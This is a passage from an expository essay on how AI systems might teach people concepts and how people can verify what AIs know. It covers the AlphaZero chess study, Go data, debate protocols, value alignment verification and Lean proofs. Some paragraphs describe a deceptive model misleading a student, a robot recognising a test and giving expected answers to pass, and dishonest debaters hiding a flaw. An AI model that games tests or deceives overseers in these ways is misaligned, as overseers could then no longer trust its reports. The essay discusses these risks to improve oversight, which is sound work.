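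The teachability filter is much looser than the definition of a teaching set. It shows only that some prototypes improve one particular network, whereas a teaching set must rule out every other concept. The prototypes the student sees come from a random split, so the filter does not identify the best examples or the fewest needed.

This student also differs from a person because its teacher is a later version of itself, so, as in subliminal learning, it may have absorbed more than the examples contain. Training on the prototypes of one concept also made the student better at random positions, so it learned more than that concept. The filter may therefore accept concepts that people cannot learn and reject others that people would find easy. Schut and colleagues acknowledged in the 2023 version of their paper that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching people.

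### Four grandmasters

The human students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's best players. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

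| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the fourth player, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16.)

One concept involves slow manoeuvres that create a weakness to exploit later. In one puzzle, the natural move is to bring White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. Black's pawn move exposes the king, so White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster chose the natural move in this puzzle, and solved none of the four puzzles for the concept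 before teaching and two of four afterwards.

The overall improvement is encouraging, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. However, any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. As a cruder check, if rises and falls were equally likely among the ten concepts whose scores changed, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

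The study also had no control group, so nobody can calculate E. The players may have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because they noticed that the answer was usually a surprising move. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but reply that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. The student network was compared with a control trained on random positions. A human equivalent would have been to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Random assignment of puzzles to the two tests prevented a systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, chance differences could be large.

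Matching AlphaZero's move is an imperfect measure of understanding its concept. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, and at least one puzzle was a drawn position with several equally good moves. Conversely, one player found AlphaZero's pawn move before any teaching but missed the queen manoeuvre that was part of the plan behind it. In another position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster thought this was wrong in practice because other moves would have kept some winning chances against a human opponent at no risk.

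If the grandmasters did learn something, it was probably when to apply ideas they already had. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on principles such as protecting the king and not giving up valuable pieces, and that these principles limit which ideas they consider in a given position. AlphaZero learned without these principles and combines familiar ideas in situations where people would not. This would explain how four puzzles could be enough to teach a concept, since the player already knows its parts. It also means that we can learn little from the result about concepts whose parts people don't know.

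### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides far more data, although most of it comes from games that weren't designed as experiments. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones. That is a large gain if the scale is comparable to the one in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and puts the loss in win probability from their suboptimal choices at 3.5%.

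The same review describes a natural experiment by Minkyu Shin and colleagues that gives better evidence about the cause. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have affected their play in other ways. Shin and colleagues also found that players made more novel moves after the programs appeared, and that this increase was associated with better decisions.

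A professional can play better moves without learning a concept, for example by memorizing an opening. Players also follow authority. Beheim (2025) recounts in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that the great player Go Seigen criticized a popular move in one opening sequence in 1996, and it soon vanished from professional play. Beheim analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived change in opening moves. If players had mainly copied the programs' openings, the change would probably have been large and lasting.

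In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at the first 200 moves of each game instead. To measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, they placed extra stones at random in each position and recorded how a Go program's forecast of who would control each area changed. Areas whose forecasts changed together count as linked, and links between nearby areas count for more. The measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. It is 1 if only two areas are linked, with strength 1, and 2 if three areas are all linked to each other with strength 1. High tension means one move can affect many areas at once.

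Professional Go games since 2016 have had higher tension than earlier ones, close to that of a superhuman program's games. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players learned from AI to handle more complexity. But tension began rising after 2008, well before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, although it rose fastest from around 2016 to 2019. In balanced positions, people also made more errors as the fights accumulated, while the programs' error rates seemed to stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions, but this doesn't show that they have the concepts programs use to handle them.

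### A strategy that people could copy

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only paths with early losses led to the 400-point links. People dislike losses and rarely explored these paths. A simple learning program found the strategy in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people had time for only six networks.

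The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were machines. Each player in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's solutions to four networks. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They then solved new networks, so memorizing a solution did not help.

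Of the 600 people in populations without machines, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it. People learned the strategy in all 15 populations that started with machines. It survived through all later generations in 9 of these populations and died out in the other 6. In each later generation of these 15 populations, about 30% to 50% of the players also described the strategy in writing, although nobody passed these descriptions on.

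People were randomly assigned to populations with or without machines, so this is much stronger evidence of teaching than the chess study. But the task was about as favourable to teaching as possible. The strategy fits into a short sentence, and anyone can understand and follow it. People lacked it only because of how they explored, so a few examples were enough. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than any person can but has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

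### Explanations that did not help

Ai and colleagues tested whether a written explanation improves on examples alone, using a strategy for finding faults. Participants saw a circuit with one broken part and had to choose the test that would give the most information about its location. The best test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible, just as a learner looking for a threshold does best by halving the range. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates one from seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each answer by this measure, with the best available test scoring 1.

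A program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Language models then translated the rules into plain English, and other language models rated the results. The researchers chose explanations from the top quarter and checked them for errors. They recruited 150 people and excluded six who took a very long time. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also received the explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then solved five problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list, all of which can be solved with the same strategy.

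The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). The study could easily have missed a small benefit with groups of this size, but it found no sign that the system met Michie's criterion.

Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, those given the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those who had only practised. The language models' explanations again made no difference. This subgroup result is more a reason for another experiment than a finding, because the researchers split the participants in several ways after the main comparison had shown no effect.

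The researchers suspect that the language models' explanations were too long. The experts wrote only the main rule, while the models wrote well-organized but wordy text. In earlier studies, explanations from similar systems had taught people a winning strategy for a game and helped them rediscover a sorting algorithm. But those studies also found that explanations did harm when understanding them took more effort than solving the problem unaided, and theorems that count examples don't measure the effort of understanding.

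The problem did not show up in the ratings that models gave the explanations. The models rated the long explanations above even the short ones that had worked on people in the earlier studies. The models in this experiment, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may explain better, but only testing their explanations on people would show whether they do.

### Examples chosen for a human mind

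A teacher can try to predict what people will learn from an example before showing it to them. *Bayesian teaching* is machine teaching in which the model of the learner is a person who starts with some beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. If D is a set of examples and h a concept, the learner's belief in h after seeing D is

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) · P(h),

where P(h) is how plausible the learner found h beforehand. The teacher prefers the examples that make the learner's belief in the target as high as possible. A teaching set is the extreme case, in which that belief reaches 100%.

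Suppose a teacher wants to convey the target "is at least 3", one of the four thresholds on the numbers 1 to 4, but can show only one example. One learner initially considers all four thresholds equally likely. The other gives "is at least 1" a 70% probability and each of the rest 10%. The table shows the probability each learner assigns to the target after each possible example.

| Example | Open-minded learner | Learner with a strong prior belief |
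|---|---|---|
| 1 is a no | 33% | 33% |
| 2 is a no | 50% | 50% |
| 3 is a yes | 33% | 11% |
| 4 is a yes | 25% | 10% |

The examples "1 is a no" and "3 is a yes" are equally useful to the open-minded learner, but "3 is a yes" is almost useless to the other learner because it fits that learner's mistaken belief. A version-space model would not capture this difference, since both learners consider the same four concepts possible.

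This matters for chess if Schut and colleagues are right that grandmasters' principles hinder their learning. A Bayesian teacher would favour puzzles in which a familiar principle leads to the wrong move. Their study also taught by example, but it selected puzzles using filters based on AlphaZero's own representations, without modelling what a grandmaster believes.

The evidence that modelling people helps to teach them is promising but limited. Modelling improved people's learning in the experiment that Liu and Zhu cite, but learners are easier to model in a simple classification task than in chess. If the model is wrong, the teacher may choose examples that correct a misconception nobody has. Ai and colleagues suggest using Bayesian models to predict which strategies people will generalize from examples and which from a machine's explanations.

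### Letting the model teach

A teacher that can talk to its student does not need a perfect model of the student in advance. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people how the models work and what they know. In *agentic interpretability*, a model converses with a person, keeps track of what the person understands, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The person gradually learns to predict the model. Traditional interpretability methods instead inspect a model's internal workings directly.

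One of their examples is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, name a new concept, and design puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The player could also ask why a different move would fail. Schut and colleagues had suggested a similar improvement, because their grandmasters saw only fixed lines of play and could not test their own ideas against AlphaZero.

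The theory of teaching supports part of this proposal, since quizzing an unfamiliar learner can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. But Kim and colleagues offer only arguments and hypothetical examples, with no experiment showing that people learn more this way.

The main danger is that a fluent teacher can make people think they understand when they do not. Even AlphaZero's bare lines of play could have this effect. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's plan for gaining space and commented, "Seems convincing to me." On a later puzzle testing the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it. One puzzle is weak evidence, but a tutor that answers every doubt fluently could make a student more confident without improving their skill. A helpful tutor may also give hints unintentionally,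 so students have to be tested alone on new problems.

Kim and colleagues recognize that conversations are hard to evaluate. Each person's replies change what the model says next, so no two people receive the same lesson, and researchers cannot easily isolate what helped. They suggest using language models in place of human students where appropriate. The circuit experiment gives a reason not to rely on this, since language models there misjudged which explanations would help people.

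They also accept that the method depends on a cooperative model, because a deceptive one could use its picture of the student to mislead more effectively. One possible check is to alter the model's internal workings during the conversation and see whether its explanations still match what it does. For high-stakes uses, such as looking for hidden goals, they think inspecting the model directly may be better, because a conversation can miss important behaviour.

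## Testing whether the concept has been learned

A teaching set also works as a test if the teacher asks for the labels instead of giving them. Suppose a student holds one of six rules for the numbers 1 to 6 (even, prime, at least 4, multiple of 3, square, divides 6). If the student answers yes for both 2 and 4, the student's rule must be "even", because no other rule fits both answers.

The shortest exact test has as many questions as the target's teaching dimension. If the questions do not form a teaching set, some other concept in the class agrees with the target on all of them, and a student who holds that concept also passes. Choosing each question in response to earlier answers doesn't shorten the test, because a student who holds the target answers every question correctly, and the questions that student is asked must still rule out every other concept.

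Checking whether a student has learned a known concept can take far fewer questions than finding out what the student believes. It takes 20 questions to find out which of a million thresholds a student holds, but only two to check that it is 370,000, one about 369,999 and one about 370,000.

Conventions that shorten teaching do not shorten tests. Under a suitable convention, a teacher can teach the concept "is even" with a single example, that 3 does not belong to it. But a student who answers "no" for 3 could just as well have learned "is at least 4" or "is a square".

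### Misunderstandings outside the class

The test works only if the class includes every misunderstanding the student might have. A student who says yes to every number also gets 2 and 4 right, but "always yes" is not one of the six rules. If the student might hold any rule at all, the teacher has to ask about all six numbers.

A student can pass a test on the cases from the lesson by memorizing those answers, without knowing how to answer any others. A teacher who taught "is even" with 2 and 4 can avoid this by testing with 1, 3 and 5, which also form a teaching set. But some concepts can't be tested exactly without reusing cases from the lesson. Every teaching set for the threshold 370,000, for example, contains both 369,999 and 370,000, since each is the only case that separates the target from a neighbouring threshold.

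Ordinary exams also depend on an assumed class of misunderstandings. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a *keystone set* as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. This is a teaching set for the class of human interpretations of the concept. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake. A language model may misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, and the same questions may then miss its mistake.

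Researchers tested whether seven models could define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Yet models that had defined a concept correctly misclassified more than a quarter of its examples, where guessing would get half wrong. They also failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. Adding several classification questions to the keystone set made it only slightly better at predicting later answers.

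These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The comparison with people is also incomplete. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would do better, but they support this with examples of the models' errors rather than human scores.

Models can also contradict themselves about a concept. In one study, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. A model that contradicts itself does not hold any one concept, so a teaching set cannot show which concept it has.

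Current models are still somewhat inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repetition.

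### Three hundred random cases

A tester who cannot list the possible misunderstandings can test the learner on random cases instead. If a learner is wrong on at least 1% of cases, the chance that it answers 299 random cases without a mistake is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. So if the learner makes no mistakes on 299 random cases, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

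Boix-Adserà's bound for distillation uses the same calculation. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. For the 1% standard, a tester who allows one mistake needs 473 cases instead of 299.

This calculation applies whatever the learner's class. It assumes that the test cases are new to the learner and come from the same source as the cases it will meet later, and that the learner does not change during the test.

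The test is strict. A learner with an error rate of 0.5% meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. Allowing repeated attempts makes the test much less strict. A learner with an error rate of exactly 1% has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even with fresh cases each time.

People rarely have time for 300 cases. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had four test puzzles per concept. Getting all four right would rule out only error rates above 53% at the same level of confidence.

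### Rare and adversarial cases

Random test cases are unlikely to reveal a rare mistake. György and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for comparing numbers: "the first is greater than the second" and "the first is at least as great as the second". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers. A learner that confuses them will almost certainly pass a test of 300 random pairs, but a tester who suspects the confusion can expose it by asking whether 7 is greater than 7.

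The paper also proves that, for any two rules that disagree on a share p of cases, a random sample of fewer than 1/(2p) cases has at least a 50% chance of including none on which they disagree. Both rules then give the sample the same labels, so nobody can tell which rule produced them. For the two comparison rules, 1/(2p) is about 2.1 billion.

Rare mistakes matter more when someone can trigger them on purpose, and they can also follow a pattern. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, could add random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training data, but later tests found that it failed on sums with long carries and on numbers that repeat a single digit. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore test their networks in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) on repeated digits as well as random ones, though such tests catch only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought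 to look for.

### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) apply the idea of a short test to a robot's goals. They want a kind of driving test that would use a few questions to show whether a given robot acts in line with a person's values.

Those values take the form of a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state of the robot's environment. The robot's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. Write V^π(s) for the total reward, by the person's standards, that the policy can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. V*(s) is the highest total that any policy could expect. The robot is *ε-value aligned* if

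V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The problem is to find the smallest set of questions that misaligned robots rarely pass and aligned robots rarely fail.

A few questions can be enough if two assumptions hold. The robot must be *rational*, meaning that it always chooses the best actions according to its own reward function. Its reward function and the person's reward function must also be weighted sums of the same known features.

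Suppose the features are the numbers of white cells (land) and blue cells (water) on a route. The person assigns −1 to white cells and −50 to blue ones. One route to the goal crosses four white cells, and a shortcut crosses one white and one blue, so the person prefers the first route by −4 to −51. A robot with weights w for white and b for blue agrees if

4w > w + b, or 3w > b.

A robot with weights of −1 and −10 passes the test even though its weights differ from the person's. A robot with weights of −1 and −2 fails because it would take the shortcut through the water.

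Each choice between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality to test the robot's weights against. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot whose weights satisfy all of these inequalities acts optimally by the person's standards throughout the environment. Some acceptable robots may fail the test because they never take certain actions that the person would accept. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them. In a small grid with a goal, land and water, two questions about routes are enough to check any rational robot.

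If the tester can ask for the robot's reward in particular states, they can find the robot's weights with at most k questions, where k is the number of features, regardless of the number of states. They can then check the inequalities by calculation.

The result fails if the tester can only watch what the robot does and cannot assume that it is rational. A robot that takes a wrong action once in a thousand visits to some state has a 90% chance of making no mistake there in 100 observations. In this setting, no finite number of observations can guarantee that a robot is exactly aligned.

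Another theorem shows that a tester can use two questions to check a rational robot across every environment with the same states and rewards. The tester builds two artificial environments in which the robot can either stay in its current state or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. Suppose the person rates a state at 0.6, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The robot should stay if the gamble has a 55% chance of success, and gamble if the chance is 65%. If it does both, its own rating for that state lies between 0.55 and 0.65.

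The theorem is less striking than it sounds because each "question" asks for the robot's entire policy. With a million states, the robot must make about two million choices. The margin around each rating must also shrink as the robot gives more weight to the future, so one test cannot cover every possible weight. The proof also omits the case of a robot that is indifferent between all states, which could make every choice correctly by chance and then do anything outside the test.

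In a driving simulation, the researchers built tests from the preferences of a simulated person. One six-question test classified robots with perfect accuracy. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Real people may have inconsistent preferences or care about features the test leaves out.

The shared features play the same role as the concept class in an ordinary teaching set. A robot that cares about something outside them can pass the test and still behave badly. The test also depends on the robot answering questions as it would act, so a robot that recognises the test and gives the expected answers would pass too.

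### Whether exact learning is necessary

György and colleagues argue that AI systems need exact learning to reason reliably. A deduction with one wrong step may reach a false conclusion, so being right on average is not enough. Perfection is also a reasonable goal in deductive reasoning because rules determine the correct answers, whereas in image recognition only data defines them. Finally, developers of a general-purpose system cannot know what inputs it will receive. The mix might be a single input repeated, so to do well on any mix, the system has to be right on every input.

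The difference between statistical and exact learning can look small in practice. In one experiment, a network trained to solve logic problems step by step was tested on problems generated in two ways. It scored 100% on the kind it had trained on and 99.9% on the other. That would be excellent by a statistical standard, but it fails an exact one, which requires every answer to be correct.

One could reply that existing methods may be good enough, because larger models and better benchmarks keep removing mistakes, and the remaining ones may stop mattering for most purposes. György and colleagues answer that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable as systems gain the power to cause catastrophes.

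It can be very hard to verify that a system has learned a concept exactly. Checking a network that compares two m-bit numbers may require testing all 2²ᵐ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 32-bit numbers. György and colleagues reply that researchers may be able to prove properties of a network without testing every input, and that exactness is worth pursuing even when nobody can confirm it.

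A third reply is to let a learned system search for answers and have a conventional program check them. György and colleagues accept that this works when the problem is already in a formal language. If another learned system has to translate the problem first, translation mistakes can still lead to wrong answers. They cite a translator that was right 76% of the time on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material.

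Events since 2025 have strengthened this last reply. Kelly and colleagues point to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Yet even the best models in their tests made mistakes on easy questions. Exact results in mathematics therefore do not require an exact learner. The case for exact learning is stronger where no program can check the answer.

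Exact learning is possible for some simple algorithms. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks on records of what an expert program read, wrote and did next. One network learned binary addition from 25 records of adding numbers with at most three digits, and then passed tests with 5,000 digits. The researchers extracted a finite set of rules from the trained network and proved that the rules work for numbers of any length. Their proof for the network itself relies on assumptions they checked only by experiment. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives guarantees for a different family of algorithms, but for infinitely wide networks.

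### Three ways to test a person

Nobody can extract the rules a person has learned and prove them correct, so a teacher has to judge by what the person does. A doctor who has studied how an AI system recognises a disease on scans could show what they have learned by predicting how the system will classify new scans, using the concept to diagnose patients, or explaining it to a colleague.

Predicting verdicts is closest to the formal definition of learning a concept, and the 300-case calculation applies to it directly. But if the disease appears on only one scan in 500, a doctor who always predicts "no" has a 55% chance of making no mistakes on 299 random scans. The test therefore needs extra positive and borderline cases. Even then, the doctor may rely on a cue that happens to accompany the disease in the test scans, such as the type of scanner. The doctor also knows from the test which concept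 to think about, so the test cannot show whether the doctor would think of it unprompted.

Watching the doctor's own diagnoses does show this, and it is closer to Michie's criterion, which is whether people do better after being taught. But a diagnosis depends on many other skills, so it can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the concept. Doctors may also understand the concept and reasonably decide not to follow it, as a grandmaster did when AlphaZero chose an immediate draw. Or they may apply a rule successfully without knowing when it stops working. Kim and colleagues consider practical measures essential, such as whether a conversation with a model helps someone debug it faster. But they also value understanding the model for its own sake, which such measures can miss.

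An explanation can reveal whether the doctor knows why the rule works and where it fails, but the doctor could also be reciting it from memory. The models that defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them show that, at least in machines, being able to explain a concept doesn't guarantee being able to apply it. Conversely, people can often do things they cannot put into words, such as speaking their native language grammatically.

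Explanations are hard to grade as well. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing education study in which 28 graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement. In a British medical examination, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. A teacher can avoid relying on a grader's opinion by using new scans to test the colleague who heard the explanation. If the colleague does well and could not before, the explanation conveyed something useful. If the colleague does poorly, the doctor may still understand the concept but have explained it badly, or the colleague may lack the background to follow.

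## Checking proofs and long arguments that people cannot follow

A colour-blind woman holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to her. A friend claims he can tell them apart. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then says whether she swapped them. If he were guessing, he would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so after 20 correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ. But she still cannot tell whether a third ball is red or green, so she has not learned the concept "is red".

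Teaching succeeds when the learner can label new cases. In this game, the weaker party only becomes convinced of one statement. This achieves much less than teaching, but it may be possible even when the weaker party cannot represent the concept.

### Questions that expose a false claim

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the *interactive proof*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has little time but can choose questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

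Suppose the prover claims to know how many inputs a certain rule answers yes to. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, counting them directly would mean checking about 10³⁰ cases. The *sum-check protocol* takes 100 rounds of questions instead. Exclusive-or, with only two inputs, is small enough to show how it works. On inputs of 0 and 1, it equals the polynomial

g(x, y) = x + y − 2xy,

and its four values add up to 2. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 3. Both parties count modulo 101, which means that they keep only remainders after division by 101.

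The verifier first asks for a formula for g(x,0) + g(x,1). The true formula is 1 for every x, so its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 2. To defend a total of 3, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 1 + x. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and substitutes it for x. The prover must now defend the claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) is 6, when it is actually 1. The verifier asks for a formula for g(5,y). The true one, 5 − 9y, would give a total of 1, so the prover sends 5 − 4y, which gives 6. The verifier picks another random number, 7, and computes g(5,7) itself. It gets −58, but the prover's formula gives −23, so the verifier knows the prover's claim is false.

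Each false formula agrees with the true one at only one of the 101 numbers, so the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101. The verifier can make this chance arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough modulus.

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to every question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These questions include which side can force a win in many board games played on large boards. The prover may need an enormous amount of computation, but the verifier needs little and can check who wins without learning a winning strategy.

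A verifier can also check a written proof while reading too little of it to learn the argument. The PCP theorem, from 1992, shows how to rewrite any proof that a computer can check so that the verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. If the statement has no valid proof, the verifier rejects whatever it receives at least half the time, and it can repeat the test to be more certain.

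### Conviction and nothing else

The colour-blind woman learns from her friend's answers only that he can tell the balls apart, because she already knows whether she swapped them. She could have written down the whole conversation beforehand. Computer scientists call a proof *zero-knowledge* if the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the conversation without the prover.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found such a proof for map colouring. Suppose a prover claims to have coloured the towns on a map with three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and puts each town's colour in a sealed envelope. The verifier picks a road at random and opens the envelopes for the towns at its two ends. If the map has 100 roads and the claim is false, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of catching the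 prover in each round. After 1,000 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the claim is true, the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random in each round.

If encryption replaces the envelopes, the method works for any statement that has a reasonably short, checkable proof. One such statement is "The Riemann hypothesis has a Lean proof of at most 17 million lines." In principle, Alpöge could have convinced everyone that he had such a proof without revealing any of it.

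### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. One system states the intermediate result after 500,000 steps. If the other accepts it, their disagreement must be in the second half of the calculation, and otherwise in the first. They repeat this with the half that remains, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, so the judge checks only that one.

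With perfect debaters, debate lets a judge with limited time settle the same range of questions as an interactive proof. But the honest debater may need an exponential amount of computation, more than anyone has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this requirement for questions that people could answer themselves by following a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgment. The honest debater then needs only slightly more than T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is.

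Human answers can vary, so the researchers also cover procedures with random answers. The number of human answers needed then grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the result is to changes in those answers. If each answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ. If a procedure accepts an argument with probability equal to the share of yes answers among 1,000, K is 1. If it accepts only when all 1,000 answers are yes, K is 1,000, so the bound is on the order of a million answers, and it would be easier to ask all 1,000 questions. The theorem therefore helps most with conclusions that don't depend on every step of a long argument.

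A dishonest debater can also choose an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose N is the product of two secret primes of 400 digits each, and the dishonest debater claims that N is prime. It divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor of N. A quick test shows that N is not prime, so the honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. To show which one, it would have to find a factor of N, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time.

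The same researchers address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a divisor. Together these chances amount to one expected divisor, so they don't support the claim that N is prime. The prover can't gain by challenging any of them unless it knows where the divisor is.

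The theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The argument by ranges is not stable. If N were prime, an honest prover who used it would have to show that each chance was exactly zero, not one in a million, so it would need a different argument. Nobody knows how many of the claims people care about have stable arguments.

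Experiments so far have tested an easier kind of debate, in which the judges lack information that the debaters can supply. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read but the debaters could quote. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help. A judge who lacks the concepts in an argument may learn much less from it.

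### What a Lean certificate leaves open

Proofs written in Lean need no debate, because a small program called the kernel checks every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains what people still have to check, especially when an AI system wrote the code. They must confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, that the code compiles and proves this statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean.

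The statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. One of Buzzard's examples looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. But the code allows all three numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

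The statement of a theorem can also be long. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. People can therefore accept a proof they don't follow, but somebody has to understand the concepts in the theorem, and if an AI system invented those concepts, it first has to teach them.

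The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had vetted its formal statement long before. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. One of the others checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

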